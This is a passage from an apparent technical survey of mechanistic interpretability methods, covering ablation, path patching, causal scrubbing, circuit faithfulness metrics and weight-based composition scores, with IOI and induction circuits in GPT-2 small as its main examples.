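| It carries the information | Probes, direct effect on the logits | Whether the behaviour depends on that information |
| The behaviour needs it | Ablation, activation patching, path patching | What the module contributes |
| It suffices together with a few others | Ablation of everything else | Whether modules outside the set do the same work |
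| It computes a named function of named inputs | Causal scrubbing, analysis of the weights | Other functions that agree on the tested data |
| It does so on new inputs | Prompts of a different kind | Kinds of prompt that nobody has tried |

The order is rough because a group of modules can be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary for it.

### Activity and information

Attention patterns are the easiest evidence to collect. At the final "to" of the IOI sentences, the name-mover heads attend to "Mary" with an average weight of 0.59. This shows which position the heads read from, but not which part of the residual stream they copy at that position or whether a later module reads the result.

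For a head that writes directly to the logits, one can calculate the effect of its output. If $h$ is the output at the last position, and $u_{\text{Mary}}$ and $u_{\text{John}}$ are the two names' rows in the unembedding matrix, the head's direct contribution to the logit difference is

$$(u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}})^\top h,$$

apart from the final normalisation. Wang and colleagues calculated the product for each name separately on 500 samples. The more a name-mover attended to a name, the more it wrote in that name's direction, with a correlation above 0.81. The same calculation says little about the inhibition heads, which act mainly through the queries of the name-movers.

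Evidence that information is present in a model's activations is easy to find but hard to interpret. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers used probes to build a large catalogue of the information in activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that conclusions from the presence of information need careful thought. A probe can succeed at points in the stream where no module reads the information. To learn whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change it and observe the effect.

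### Removing a module's contribution

Ablation replaces a module's output with a value that should not contain the information of interest. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the module's average output over a reference set, and resample ablation uses its output on another input.

Suppose a head adds 11 along some direction when a sentence is in the past tense and 9 when it is in the present tense, and a later neuron outputs the amount by which this value exceeds 9. The neuron normally outputs 2 for the past tense and 0 for the present tense. After zero ablation, it outputs 0 for every sentence, as it normally does for the present tense. If both tenses are equally common, mean ablation makes it output 1, which never happens in a normal run. Resampling makes it output 2 or 0, but the output no longer depends on the tense of the current sentence.

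Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, perhaps because later modules rely on a head's average output as a constant. They therefore used mean ablation, averaging over sentences with three unrelated names, separately for each sentence template. Averaging over the IOI sentences themselves would have removed too little, because one name occurs twice in all of them and the average output would still have contained that information.

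*Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, argues for resampling, which replaces a module's output with its output on a different input. When researchers claim that a model doesn't use an output, they usually mean that the output carries no information relevant to the task. Resampling matches this claim most closely, because the replacement values have their usual distribution and lose only their connection to the current input. Replacing the output with enormous numbers would test the stronger claim that the model makes no use of it at all, but this would destroy the behaviour of almost any model.

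An experiment on GPT-2 small shows that the replacement value can matter. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) used prompts such as "The organization estimates that 40-", which the model continues with another number 88.1% of the time. This fell to 82.5% when they added random noise to the number in the input to head 5.6, but stayed at 88.0% when they gave the head the input from a prompt with a different number. Head 6.1 behaved similarly. They suggest that both heads help to recognise that some number precedes the hyphen, which is information that noise removes but a different number preserves. Whether the behaviour "needs" head 5.6 therefore depends on whether the behaviour is defined as producing any number or a suitable one.

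Ablations also provide evidence of necessity in larger models. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova ablated a small number of induction heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Performance on abstract pattern-recognition tasks fell by up to about 32%, to near chance. As with the smaller models, the result doesn't show how these heads find the right token. An ablation with little or no effect is even harder to interpret, because later modules can make up for the missing output. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name-movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

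### Patching values and paths

Activation patching runs a model on two prompts that differ in one relevant respect and inserts an internal value from one run into the other. Replacing a value in the original run with the corresponding value from the altered run tests whether the behaviour needs the information in the replaced value. Inserting the original value into the altered run tests whether that value is enough to restore the behaviour. One can also insert only the part of a vector that lies in a chosen subspace, though this raises additional problems. In every version, all later modules receive the new value, so the result combines the effects of every route from the patched module to the output.

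Path patching isolates one route. To test whether an inhibition head affects the output through a name-mover's queries, Wang and colleagues proceeded as follows.

1. They ran the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, and stored all activations.
2. They ran the original sentence again with every attention head fixed at its stored output, except for the inhibition head, whose output they took from the altered sentence. They let the MLP layers recompute.
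3. They recorded the query that the name-mover would have formed in this run.
4. They ran the original sentence once more, inserted the recorded query, and let everything after it recompute.

Fixing the other heads in the second step blocks any route that passes through them, so the change in the logit difference in the last run measures the effect of this connection alone. When Wang and colleagues patched the connection for all four inhibition heads at once, the name-movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

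Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended the method to any set of paths from the input to the output. Take a model with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, that add their outputs to the stream. Its output is $f_1(f_0(x)+x) + f_0(x) + x$, in which the input $x$ occurs four times, once for each path. Giving each occurrence its own label yields

$$f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0 .$$

If $f_1$ reads from a subspace that $f_0$ does not write to, replacing $x_3$ with any other input does not change the output. A hypothesis is then a list of paths that matter. The test gives all the other paths a different input and measures how much the output changes.

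They tested the standard account of induction in this way, on a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. Head 0.0 seemed to be the previous-token head, and heads 1.5 and 1.6 the induction heads. A score of 0% means that the account does no better than ignoring the induction heads, and 100% means that it reproduces the model's loss on every token. The full account scored 28.2%, while its separate claims about values, queries and keys scored 64.1%, 48.7% and 53.3%, respectively.

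Three additions improved the score. Many first-layer heads attend partly to the current token and so write a second, transformed copy of it into the stream. Letting the induction heads read these copies, and letting keys use what any first-layer head moved from the previous token, raised the score to 48.6%. Letting queries and keys depend on the last three tokens raised it to 55.2%. Head 1.5 also seemed to copy tokens that are generally likely to recur, whether or not the preceding token matched, and adding the paths needed for this raised the score to 73.5%. The two-step mechanism is therefore part of what these heads do, but far from all of it.

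### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Path patching with a list of important paths tests whether those paths are sufficient, so passing doesn't rule out that other paths have the same effect. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of identical modules whose majority vote determines the output. Any majority of these modules explains the output perfectly, so the test can't detect the remaining minority.

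Wang and colleagues designed three criteria for the IOI circuit to address this problem. Let $M$ be the full model, and let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference after mean-ablating every head outside the circuit $C$.

Faithfulness requires $F(C)$ to be close to $F(M)$. The difference was 0.46, or 13% of the full model's 3.56, which gives the figure of 87% for this circuit. Because $F$ is an average, sentences on which the circuit does better than the model can offset sentences on which it does worse.

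Completeness requires the circuit and the model to remain similar when one removes the same heads from both. For every subset $K$ of the circuit,

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. If a model contains two identical circuits and either is enough, a hypothesis with only one of them is perfectly faithful. Setting $K$ to that circuit exposes the omission, because nothing remains of the hypothesis while the model still performs the task. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test only some. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small differences. A greedy search, which added heads one at a time to make the difference as large as possible, found subsets with differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These subsets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation. By this criterion,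 the circuit is clearly incomplete.

Minimality requires each head to affect the result once some suitable set of other heads is removed. Each of the 26 heads changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value, which is a low threshold.

Wang and colleagues also assembled a simpler circuit of 13 heads, which left out the backup and negative name-movers and some of the induction and duplicate-token heads. It was about as faithful as the full circuit, so faithfulness alone could not have shown that half the heads were missing. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads did show this. Leaving out the negative name-movers may even raise a circuit's score, since these heads lower the logit of the correct name. *Causal Scrubbing* cites them as a case where an incomplete hypothesis can look better than it is.

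### How the scores depend on the method

A figure such as 87% describes a circuit together with a way of ablating everything else. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identify six choices that define such a test:

- the size of the units (layers, heads, neurons or learned features);
- whether one ablates whole units, single connections or complete paths;
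- the replacement value;
- the token positions;
- whether one destroys information in a normal run or restores it in an altered one;
- whether one intervenes on the circuit or on everything outside it.

In a comparison of seven earlier studies, no two made all six choices the same way. Varying these choices for existing circuits often changed the scores substantially.

Wang and colleagues specified the connections of the IOI circuit but evaluated it by ablating whole heads. Their score therefore doesn't test whether the connections they left out are unimportant, because every head in the circuit still receives the outputs of all the earlier heads in it. The direction of the intervention also matters. If one runs an altered prompt and restores the circuit's activations from the original prompt, the restored information can also travel along connections outside the circuit. Running the original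 prompt and ablating every connection outside the circuit prevents this, so it is a stricter test, though both procedures are called faithfulness.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation is part of the definition of the task a circuit has to perform. A score is hard to use without a full description of the ablation, and scores from different papers are even harder to compare. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) cites Miller and colleagues for the finding that changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of circuit-discovery methods, and its software reports several measures for this reason. Even under a single fixed method, different circuits can get equal scores.

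It is also unclear how high a score should be. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) replaces the informal threshold with statistical tests of three properties that an ideal circuit would have.

- **Equivalence:** on a random example, the circuit and the full model are equally likely to outperform each other, within a tolerance.
- **Independence:** after one removes the circuit, the performance of what remains is statistically independent of the full model's performance across examples.
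- **Minimality:** removing any connection from the circuit matters more than removing a connection that one has added at random.

They applied the tests to four circuits that researchers had found in trained models and to two that Tracr had built into a model. Tracr compiles a human-written program into the weights of a transformer, so the correct circuit is known in advance. The four circuits from trained models are the induction circuit, the IOI circuit, the docstring circuit, which completes the documentation of computer code, and the greater-than circuit, which continues phrases such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

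| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

The equivalence test counts how often the circuit scores higher than the model and ignores the size of the difference. A circuit that is slightly worse than the model on every sentence therefore fails, while one that is much better on half the sentences and much worse on the other half passes. The independence test can fail for reasons that have little to do with the mechanism. For example, if one of the two names is more common, that could raise the scores of both the full model and the remainder. Passing a test means only that the data did not rule out the ideal property, and passing is easier with few examples.

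The IOI circuit's failure on minimality does not necessarily contradict Wang and colleagues, because the two tests differ. Wang and colleagues tested heads and could choose, for each head, a set of removals that showed its importance. Shi and colleagues tested single connections and compared them with random ones. They also compared circuits with random subgraphs and found that the circuits from trained models were far from random. Two of these circuits could lose 20% of their connections with little effect on how well they approximated the model. The circuits seem to contain many of the right connections along with some superfluous ones.

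### Models with a known circuit

The Tracr results serve as a control by showing that a correct circuit can pass the tests. If correct circuits had failed, failures in trained models would not count against the proposed circuits. But passing is easier in a compiled model because it contains little besides its program, so almost nothing outside the circuit can help with the task or interfere with it. The results therefore don't show how often an incorrect circuit would pass in a model such as GPT-2 small, which also performs many other computations.

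Researchers can use two shared benchmarks for such comparisons. InterpBench provides models with known circuits, and the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) followed in 2025. Seth and colleagues describe both benchmarks as fixed collections of tasks for ranking discovery methods, and say that users can't extend them with their own data. When a circuit is known, researchers can count the correct and incorrect connections that a method finds. The circuits in an ordinary trained model aren't known in advance, so a ranking has to rely on measures such as faithfulness, and it depends on the ablation in the way Miller and colleagues describe.

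The range of tested cases also remains narrow. Seth and colleagues' software includes 13 discovery methods. The developers have tried six on four families of models, and have validated the other seven only on GPT-2 and the IOI task. Evaluation still has no agreed standard in 2026, so Barez and colleagues propose a framework with five dimensions.

### Testing a named function

Researchers can run the tests of sufficiency without stating what a module computes. If they propose a specific function, they can sometimes test it using the weights. Wang and colleagues claimed that name-movers copy whatever name they attend to. They took the residual stream at the position of a name, after the first MLP layer, and multiplied it by a name-mover's OV map and then by the unembedding matrix. This simulates a head that attends to the name with full weight. The name's logit was among the five highest in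 over 95% of 1,000 samples for each of the three heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head. When Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of the OV map, the negative name-movers scored 98%, compared with 12% for an average head. These results are good evidence about what the OV maps do, but the test doesn't examine what determines where the heads attend.

Causal scrubbing tests a stated function by swapping activations that should be interchangeable if the function is correct. It works as follows.

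1. The researcher draws a small graph of named steps, such as "is the first number greater than 3?", and assigns each step to a part of the model.
2. The procedure starts at the output and works back towards the input. At each part with a named step, it picks another input from the dataset on which that step has the same result, and uses the part's activation from that input.
3. For each part that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant, it uses the activation from a random input.
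4. It repeats this for many examples and compares the average performance with that of the unmodified model.

If part A of a model computes whether the first number is greater than 3, replacing its activation on (5, 6, 7) with its activation on (8, 0, 4) should not reduce performance. If performance falls, either A distinguishes 5 from 8 in some way that matters, or another part of the hypothesis is wrong. More specific hypotheses permit more swaps, so they are easier to refute. In a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance, two partial accounts of the mechanism recovered 88% and 84% of the performance, and an account combining them recovered 72%.

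A companion post, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, tests the textbook account on a model with the same design as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' model. The test covered only tokens after which induction is often useful. The normal loss on these tokens was 0.160, and giving the induction heads another, randomly chosen text raised it to 0.213. The table shows how much of this difference each hypothesis recovered for queries, keys and values separately and for all three together.

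| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also reads first-layer heads, using their average attention to the relevant token | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Previous-token head and three other first-layer heads run unaltered | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Those three heads instead act as if they attended only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

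The hypothesis that recovers 91%, the highest score, leaves four heads unchanged and so explains little about them. The last hypothesis recovers five points less but is a better explanation because it specifies what three of those heads contribute. In many texts, these three heads attend to earlier copies of the current token, which in the first layer produces the same output as attending to the current token itself.

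The scores are somewhat higher than with path patching. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues averaged the absolute change in loss over ordinary text, so errors in opposite directions could not cancel. But under both methods, the textbook account explains only around a third of the effect, and the rest involves several first-layer heads and more than one preceding token.

A high score would not establish the function beyond doubt, because causal scrubbing can't distinguish two properties that always occur together in the dataset, and it can't test a swap if no other input has the required property. Low scores are hard to interpret too. One of the method's developers later expressed confusion about them in a comment on the post. The developer thought a score of 95% would suggest that an explanation is basically correct, but a score of 50% could belong to an explanation that lacks minor details or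 to one that is useless in practice. The developer proposed judging explanations by what they allow people to do, such as construct inputs on which the model fails. Another commenter worried that the method sets too high a bar for a legitimate circuit.

### New inputs

Wang and colleagues tested the IOI circuit on different data and also constructed inputs on which the model fails. To see whether the circuit's heads behave similarly elsewhere, they ran GPT-2 small on sequences of 100 random tokens, with each sequence repeated once. The two previous-token heads had the highest scores in the model for attending to the preceding token. Duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the top three for attending to an earlier copy of the current token, and induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five for attending to the token after that copy. Head 0.10, another duplicate-token head in the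 circuit, did not attend to the earlier copy in this way. On ordinary web text it attends to duplicates only at short range, which may be why it failed on copies 100 tokens apart.

For the second test, Wang and colleagues reasoned that if the model finds the right name by excluding the repeated one, it should fail when both names occur twice. One example inserts "Mary had a good day" between a sentence that names John and Mary and one in which John gives away a bottle of milk. The model preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of such cases, compared with 0.7% for the original sentences. When the added sentence mentioned John instead of Mary, the error rate was 0.4%, so the longer text did not cause the errors. The result confirms a modest prediction of the circuit, and they concede that people could have found these examples without it.

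### A worked specification

The claim that a head's output causes later heads to avoid a particular name has at least six parts, and each can be false even if the others are true. The table lists them for an inhibition head in GPT-2 small, using the example sentence about Mary and John.

| Part of the claim | Observations that would confirm it | Observations that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The head responds to the repeated name | Its output changes with the repeated name, and is interchangeable between sentences that share the name and its positions but differ in the object or place | Swapping outputs between such sentences changes which name the model predicts |
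| Later heads use the output | Patching only the path to the name-movers' queries raises their attention to "John" | The effect vanishes when one patches only that path |
| The output tells them to avoid a name | An output from a sentence in which "Mary" is the repeated name makes them attend to "John" | They attend to "Mary" as before, or attend less to both names |
| It specifies a name, not a place | An output with the right position but another name removes most of the effect | The effect largely survives a change of name and reverses with a change of position |
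| This head does it alone | The results hold when one changes only this head | The results appear only when one changes several heads together |
| It does so in general | The results hold for other wordings and for sentences with more names | The head tracks something that coincides with the repeated name only in the original templates |

Wang and colleagues' experiments provide evidence on most of these parts. Path patching confirmed the second part for each of the four inhibition heads. The third part holds for the four heads together. When they inserted these heads' outputs from sentences where "Mary" was the repeated name, the name-movers attended to "John" and copied it.

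The evidence goes against the fourth part. In the experiments with altered sentences, the position of the repeated name mattered more than the name itself. The fifth part remains open, because these experiments changed all four heads at once. The sixth also remains open, because in the sentences with two repeated names, the inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as to the second "John", a case that the original analysis does not cover. The evidence therefore supports the claim that the four heads together send the name-movers information mainly about which position to avoid, in sentences built from the templates that Wang and colleagues used.

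## Can the channels between modules be found in the weights alone?

The experiments on the inhibition heads started from a known behaviour and prompts that elicit it, but an analysis of the weights needs neither. Training fixes the directions that each module reads and writes, so researchers can in principle compare every write with every later read and list the channels before running the model on any text. The list is useful only if the connections that matter can be distinguished from the rest.

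### The composition score

Later papers use the name "composition score" for Elhage and colleagues' measure of how strongly two heads compose. For a writer with output matrix $W$ and a reader with input matrix $R$, it is

$$C = \frac{\lVert RW \rVert_F}{\lVert R \rVert_F\, \lVert W \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For two heads, $RW$ is the matrix product for key, query or value composition.

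The singular value decomposition (SVD) makes it easier to see what affects the score. It expresses any matrix as a sum of rank-one parts, $W = \sum_\ell s_\ell\, a_\ell b_\ell^\top$. Each part reads its input along the direction $b_\ell$, multiplies the result by the singular value $s_\ell$, and writes it along $a_\ell$. The reading directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the writing directions. An OV map in GPT-2 small has at most 64 such parts.

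Wang (the sole author of *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, not the lead author of the IOI study) proves that

$$C^2 = \sum_{k,\ell} p_k\, q_\ell \cos^2\theta_{k\ell}.$$

Here $q_\ell$ is part $\ell$'s share of the writer's total squared singular values, $p_k$ is the same share for part $k$ of the reader, and $\theta_{k\ell}$ is the angle between the direction that part $\ell$ writes and the direction that part $k$ reads. The shares on each side sum to 1, so $C^2$ is a weighted average of squared cosines. Randomly rotating the writer's directions while keeping its singular values gives $C^2$ an expected value of exactly $1/d$. In GPT-2 small, this chance level is 1/768, which corresponds to a score of about 0.036.

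The weights in this average can matter more than the directions. Suppose a writer writes to the first two axes of a four-dimensional stream with singular values 3 and 1, and a reader reads from the same two axes. If the reader's singular values are also 3 and 1, $C^2 = 0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. If they are 1 and 3 instead, $C^2 = 2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.18$, which is below the chance level of 0.25 even though the write and read subspaces are identical.

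### Why the score is noisy in GPT-2 small

Elhage and colleagues used the composition score to find the induction circuit in a two-layer model. The score works much less well in GPT-2 small. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found in *Talking Heads* that pairs of heads that interact in the IOI circuit did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

A narrow channel is easy to miss in the average. Suppose two heads each spread their squared singular values evenly over 64 parts, and one writing direction exactly matches one reading direction. The match adds $(1/64)^2 \approx 0.00024$ to $C^2$, less than a fifth of the chance level of 0.0013. Trained heads also overlap in many other ways, and differences in that overlap can hide such a small addition.

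Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, object that the composition score is dominated by directions with large singular values, depends on how the product is factorised, and changes substantially under routine preprocessing of the weights. Their measure, the projection kernel, ignores the singular values and compares only the subspaces. It finds the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other, repeats this among the directions perpendicular to those already chosen, and adds up the squared cosines of the angles. For two heads in GPT-2 small, it ranges from 0 to 64, and random subspaces would give about $64^2/768 \approx 5.3$. In the four-dimensional example, it is 2, the maximum, for both versions of the reader.

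In a two-layer attention-only model, the projection kernel was high for the connections from both previous-token heads to the strongest induction head, while the composition score was high for only one of these connections. In GPT-2 small, the two measures rank most pairs of heads similarly, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the correlation falls to between −0.25 and 0.19. Part of this drop is a selection effect, because a pair can enter the group by scoring high on just one measure.

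The projection kernel's top 20 connections through queries include one from inhibition head 8.10 to name-mover head 9.6. Its top 20 through keys include connections from previous-token heads 4.11 and 5.6 to induction heads. Only one of its top 20 connections through values joins two heads with known roles. Yamagiwa and colleagues extended the published lists of previous-token and induction heads using their own tests, which made matches more likely for both measures.

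Wang points out a drawback of ignoring singular values. The key matrix may read a direction that no query ever matches. The QK map gives that direction a singular value near zero, so it adds almost nothing to the composition score, whereas a measure based on the key matrix alone counts it in full.

### Splitting heads into rank-one parts

Merullo and colleagues applied the composition score to one part of a head at a time. In the example with 64 equal parts, isolating the matching part of the writer raises the contribution to $C^2$ from $(1/64)^2$ to $1/64$, which is 12 times the chance level. They numbered the parts from zero and added that number to the head's label, so 8.6.2 is the third part of head 8.6.

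They started with connections the IOI study had already established. For the query connection from inhibition head 8.6 to name-mover 9.9, the score of part 8.6.2 was five standard deviations above the average for that head's parts. A single part also dominated in each of the other inhibition heads. For the value connection from duplicate-token head 3.0 to the inhibition heads, two parts stood out. These are the one- and two-dimensional channels mentioned earlier.

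To test whether the model uses a part, they set the part's singular value to zero, rebuilt the head's matrices and ran the edited model on IOI sentences. They measured inhibition as head 9.9's attention to "Mary" minus its attention to the first "John". Deleting the highest-scoring part of one inhibition head generally reduced this difference by 7 to 14%, but had little effect for head 7.3. These reductions are modest, but each edit removed only one of 64 parts from one of four heads that do similar work.

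The reverse edit is more informative. Keeping only the highest-scoring part of each inhibition head reduced the difference in attention from 0.7 to 0.3, while keeping only the part with the largest singular value reduced it to 0.04. The direction in which a head can write most strongly is therefore not the one that carries this signal.

They also replaced a head's entire output with a multiple of one part's writing direction, so that the output lay on a line. For part 8.10.1, moving one way along this line made head 9.9 avoid the first name in the sentence, and moving the other way made it avoid the second, regardless of which name was the correct answer. Random heads and other parts did not have this effect. The result agrees with the IOI study's finding that the inhibition signal mostly concerns position, and it locates much of that signal on a line that one can calculate from the weights.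 However, interventions on subspaces can mislead, so this kind of evidence needs further checks.

The method found no such channel for key composition. When Merullo and colleagues compared the parts of previous-token head 4.11 with induction head 5.5, none stood out. The two heads may still be connected, since splitting a head into parts helps to find narrow channels and this one may be broad. One dimension can carry a signal that distinguishes two positions, but an induction head needs the identity of the previous token, which is one of about 50,000, and one or two dimensions are probably too few for that.

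The parts are not always well defined, because when two singular values are equal, any pair of perpendicular directions in the plane they share works equally well. *formalizing composition*, a forum post about the score, argues that a measure of composition shouldn't depend on which pair is chosen. The score of a single part does depend on it, although the score of two whole matrices doesn't. So where singular values are nearly equal, a small change in the weights could move a channel from one part to a mixture of two.

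### A limit on recalling lists

If the inhibition channel carries positions, it might help the model choose among more than two items. Merullo and colleagues tested this with prompts that list some objects to buy and then name all but one of them in a different order. The model has to supply the missing object. They wrote 250 prompts for each list length from 3 to 20. The inhibition heads were highly active on this task and attended to the repeated objects.

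With more than two objects, the experimenters could direct head 9.9 to the first or last object by moving along a single line, but they could not reliably direct it to the objects in between. They therefore varied three inhibition parts together and recorded which object head 9.9 attended to most at each point on a three-dimensional grid. The space divided into regions, one for each position in the list. Each additional object added another wedge, and at around nine or ten objects the wedges became small and began to break up.

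They then set the three parts to values from the region for the correct object. Accuracy rose from 64% to 86% on lists of three, and to about 51% on lists of eight, roughly what the unmodified model achieves on lists of four. The intervention uses the position of the correct answer, which the model would normally have to work out, so it doesn't measure how well the model could do unaided. But it shows that the channel can control recall in a task other than IOI.

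Merullo and colleagues propose that the model fails because longer lists crowd the space. The breakdown of the regions is consistent with this, but other limits that appear at similar lengths could also explain the failures, and GPT-2 small already makes many errors with three objects, when the regions are large. The larger Pythia-6.9B performs well up to about ten objects. Merullo and colleagues don't claim that larger models have the same limit or use the same mechanism. In Pythia-160m, they found an inhibition head that communicates with a mover head mainly through one part.

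### Finding the parts that matter on a given input

A composition score is the same for every text, but a head's attention depends on the text. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, use the SVD to ask which parts of a QK map produce a particular attention score. They add a constant entry of 1 to each stream vector so that the matrix can include the biases. Before division by $\sqrt{64}$, the score between positions $i$ and $j$ is then

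$$\sum_{k=0}^{63} \sigma_k\, (u_k^\top \tilde x_i)\, (v_k^\top \tilde x_j),$$

where $\tilde x$ is the extended stream vector, $\sigma_k$ is a singular value of the extended matrix, and $u_k$ and $v_k$ are the directions that part $k$ reads at the two positions.

The 64 terms are divided into signal and noise. The noise is the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less, and the signal is the rest. Suppose six terms of 9, 6, 2, 1, −1 and −3 add up to a score of 14. The last four sum to −1, and adding the 6 would make the sum positive, so the signal consists of the 9 and the 6. In GPT-2 small, the signal usually has 20 or fewer terms, and often only two or three. The same was true for ordinary text unrelated to IOI.

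Heads with different roles use different numbers of parts of their QK maps. When attending strongly to one token, previous-token head 4.11 mostly uses a single part, and inhibition head 8.6 repeatedly uses about six. Duplicate-token head 3.0 uses many, which makes sense for a head that has to check whether two tokens are identical. These counts describe what a head reads when choosing where to attend, so they don't conflict with the absence of a narrow channel from 4.11 to 5.5, which concerns what 4.11 writes.

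To trace a circuit, Franco and Crovella proceed backwards from a head that places more than half of its attention on one token.

1. They find the signal terms for that pair of positions.
2. They project the output of every earlier head onto the directions in those terms, at the position it wrote to.
3. They keep the smallest set of earlier heads that accounts for at least 70% of the total contribution.
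4. They repeat the procedure for each head in that set that also attends mainly to one token.

The trace needs one run per prompt and no altered prompts. The weights supply the directions, but the trace also uses activations, so it is not an analysis of weights alone. These directions make a large difference. In a search for heads that influence name-mover 10.0 using all 64 terms, many earlier heads had high contributions and the known ones did not stand out. With only the signal terms, inhibition head 8.6 stood out clearly.

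On 256 IOI prompts, about 52% of the heads in the trace's most frequent connections belong to the published circuit, and these connections include 69% of the circuit's heads. The published circuit is incomplete, so some of the other heads in the trace may also belong in it. One of these, head 2.8, attends to the verb and appears to pass information to heads 4.11 and 8.6.

They also tested individual connections by subtracting the signal from an earlier head's output. Most of these subtractions lowered the model's preference for the correct name, while adding the signal a second time raised it. As a control, they made the same changes along randomly chosen parts that were not in the signal. The length of the residual stream usually changed by less than 1%, so the effects did not come from a large disturbance. However, the traces cover only attention heads and leave out what MLP layers contribute.

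### A map of all potential connections

In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, a preprint from August 2026, Wang extends the composition score to every possible writer and reader in a model, including neurons, the embedding and the unembedding. For two neurons, the score is the absolute cosine between the earlier neuron's write vector and the later neuron's read vector. Wang calculated all these scores for seven models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The largest map took 11 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

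In the trained models, 70 to 89% of head pairs scored at least two standard deviations above or below chance, averaged over the three kinds of composition. The table gives the shares for some of these models.

| Model | Keys, above / below | Queries, above / below | Values, above / below |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, untrained | 2% / 2% | 2% / 2% | 2% / 2% |
| GPT-2 small | 55% / 34% | 61% / 27% | 25% / 65% |
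| Pythia-160m | 50% / 27% | 65% / 16% | 21% / 63% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 84% / 4% | 50% / 10% | 31% / 50% |

Training arranges the subspaces. In Pythia-160m, most key and query pairs already scored above chance after 1,000 training steps, while almost all of the low scores developed later. A score below chance means the writer's output lies mostly outside the directions that the reader amplifies. Wang has no explanation for why this is so common in value composition.

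Wang's formula leaves out the rotation that rotary encoding applies in the Pythia models, so the key and query figures for these models reflect only the QK map for a token that attends to itself. Merullo and colleagues consider query and key scores unsuitable for models with this kind of encoding.

In GPT-2 small, 47% of all candidate connections between heads score above chance, so that standard is too loose to identify a circuit. Wang therefore compares each connection with others of the same kind that span the same number of layers, and keeps only the outliers, which are 1,051 of the 28,512 candidates. A clustering algorithm then divides the heads into five groups with relatively many connections inside each group. One group of 30 heads contains all five heads that behave most like induction heads, along with name-movers 9.6 and 9.9.

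Wang tested this group on sequences of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. The model's loss is normally 12.4 nats lower on the copy. Mean-ablating all 30 heads removed 94.7% of this advantage, compared with a median of 1.9% for random groups with the same number of heads in each layer. Ablating only the five induction heads removed 60.8%. The group therefore contains other heads that matter for copying, which a search for induction heads would miss.

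Random heads are an easy comparison, though. A more demanding one would be 30 heads chosen for their attention to previous or repeated tokens, since ablating those might remove as much of the copying advantage, and choosing them requires no map. Ablating the group chosen with the map also raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.51 nats, compared with 0.09 for the five induction heads. The results for the other models vary. The next table gives the share of the copying advantage that each ablation removed.

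| Model | Heads in the group | Five induction heads | Whole group | Random, matched by layer | Random, from outside the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-medium | 47 | 4.7% | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2-large | 184 | 3.6% | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 | 63.7% | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160m | 25 | 60.0% | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 | 41.3% | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

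A figure above 100% means that the copy became harder to predict than the first block. The replication is clearest in GPT-2-medium. In GPT-Neo, random ablations do so much damage that the result provides little evidence, and Wang treats it as a caveat. The group in GPT-2-large contains a quarter of the model's heads, and removing it adds 4.8 nats to the loss on ordinary text. In Pythia-2.8B, the group contains 443 of 1,024 heads, including more than half of the heads in many layers. The layer-matched random groups therefore share 222 heads with it, which explains their large effect.

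The map also includes neurons. In GPT-2 small, 140,927 neuron pairs have an absolute cosine of at least 0.2, compared with about 14 expected for random directions. To test whether such scores are predictive, Wang ranked neurons by their connections to the five induction heads and ablated the top 1,000. This removed 19.5% of the copying advantage, while ablating random neurons from the same layers removed 0.1%. Ablating only the top 100 had almost no effect, so the neurons' contribution to copying is spread over hundreds of them.

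### The proposed "induction-critical" plane

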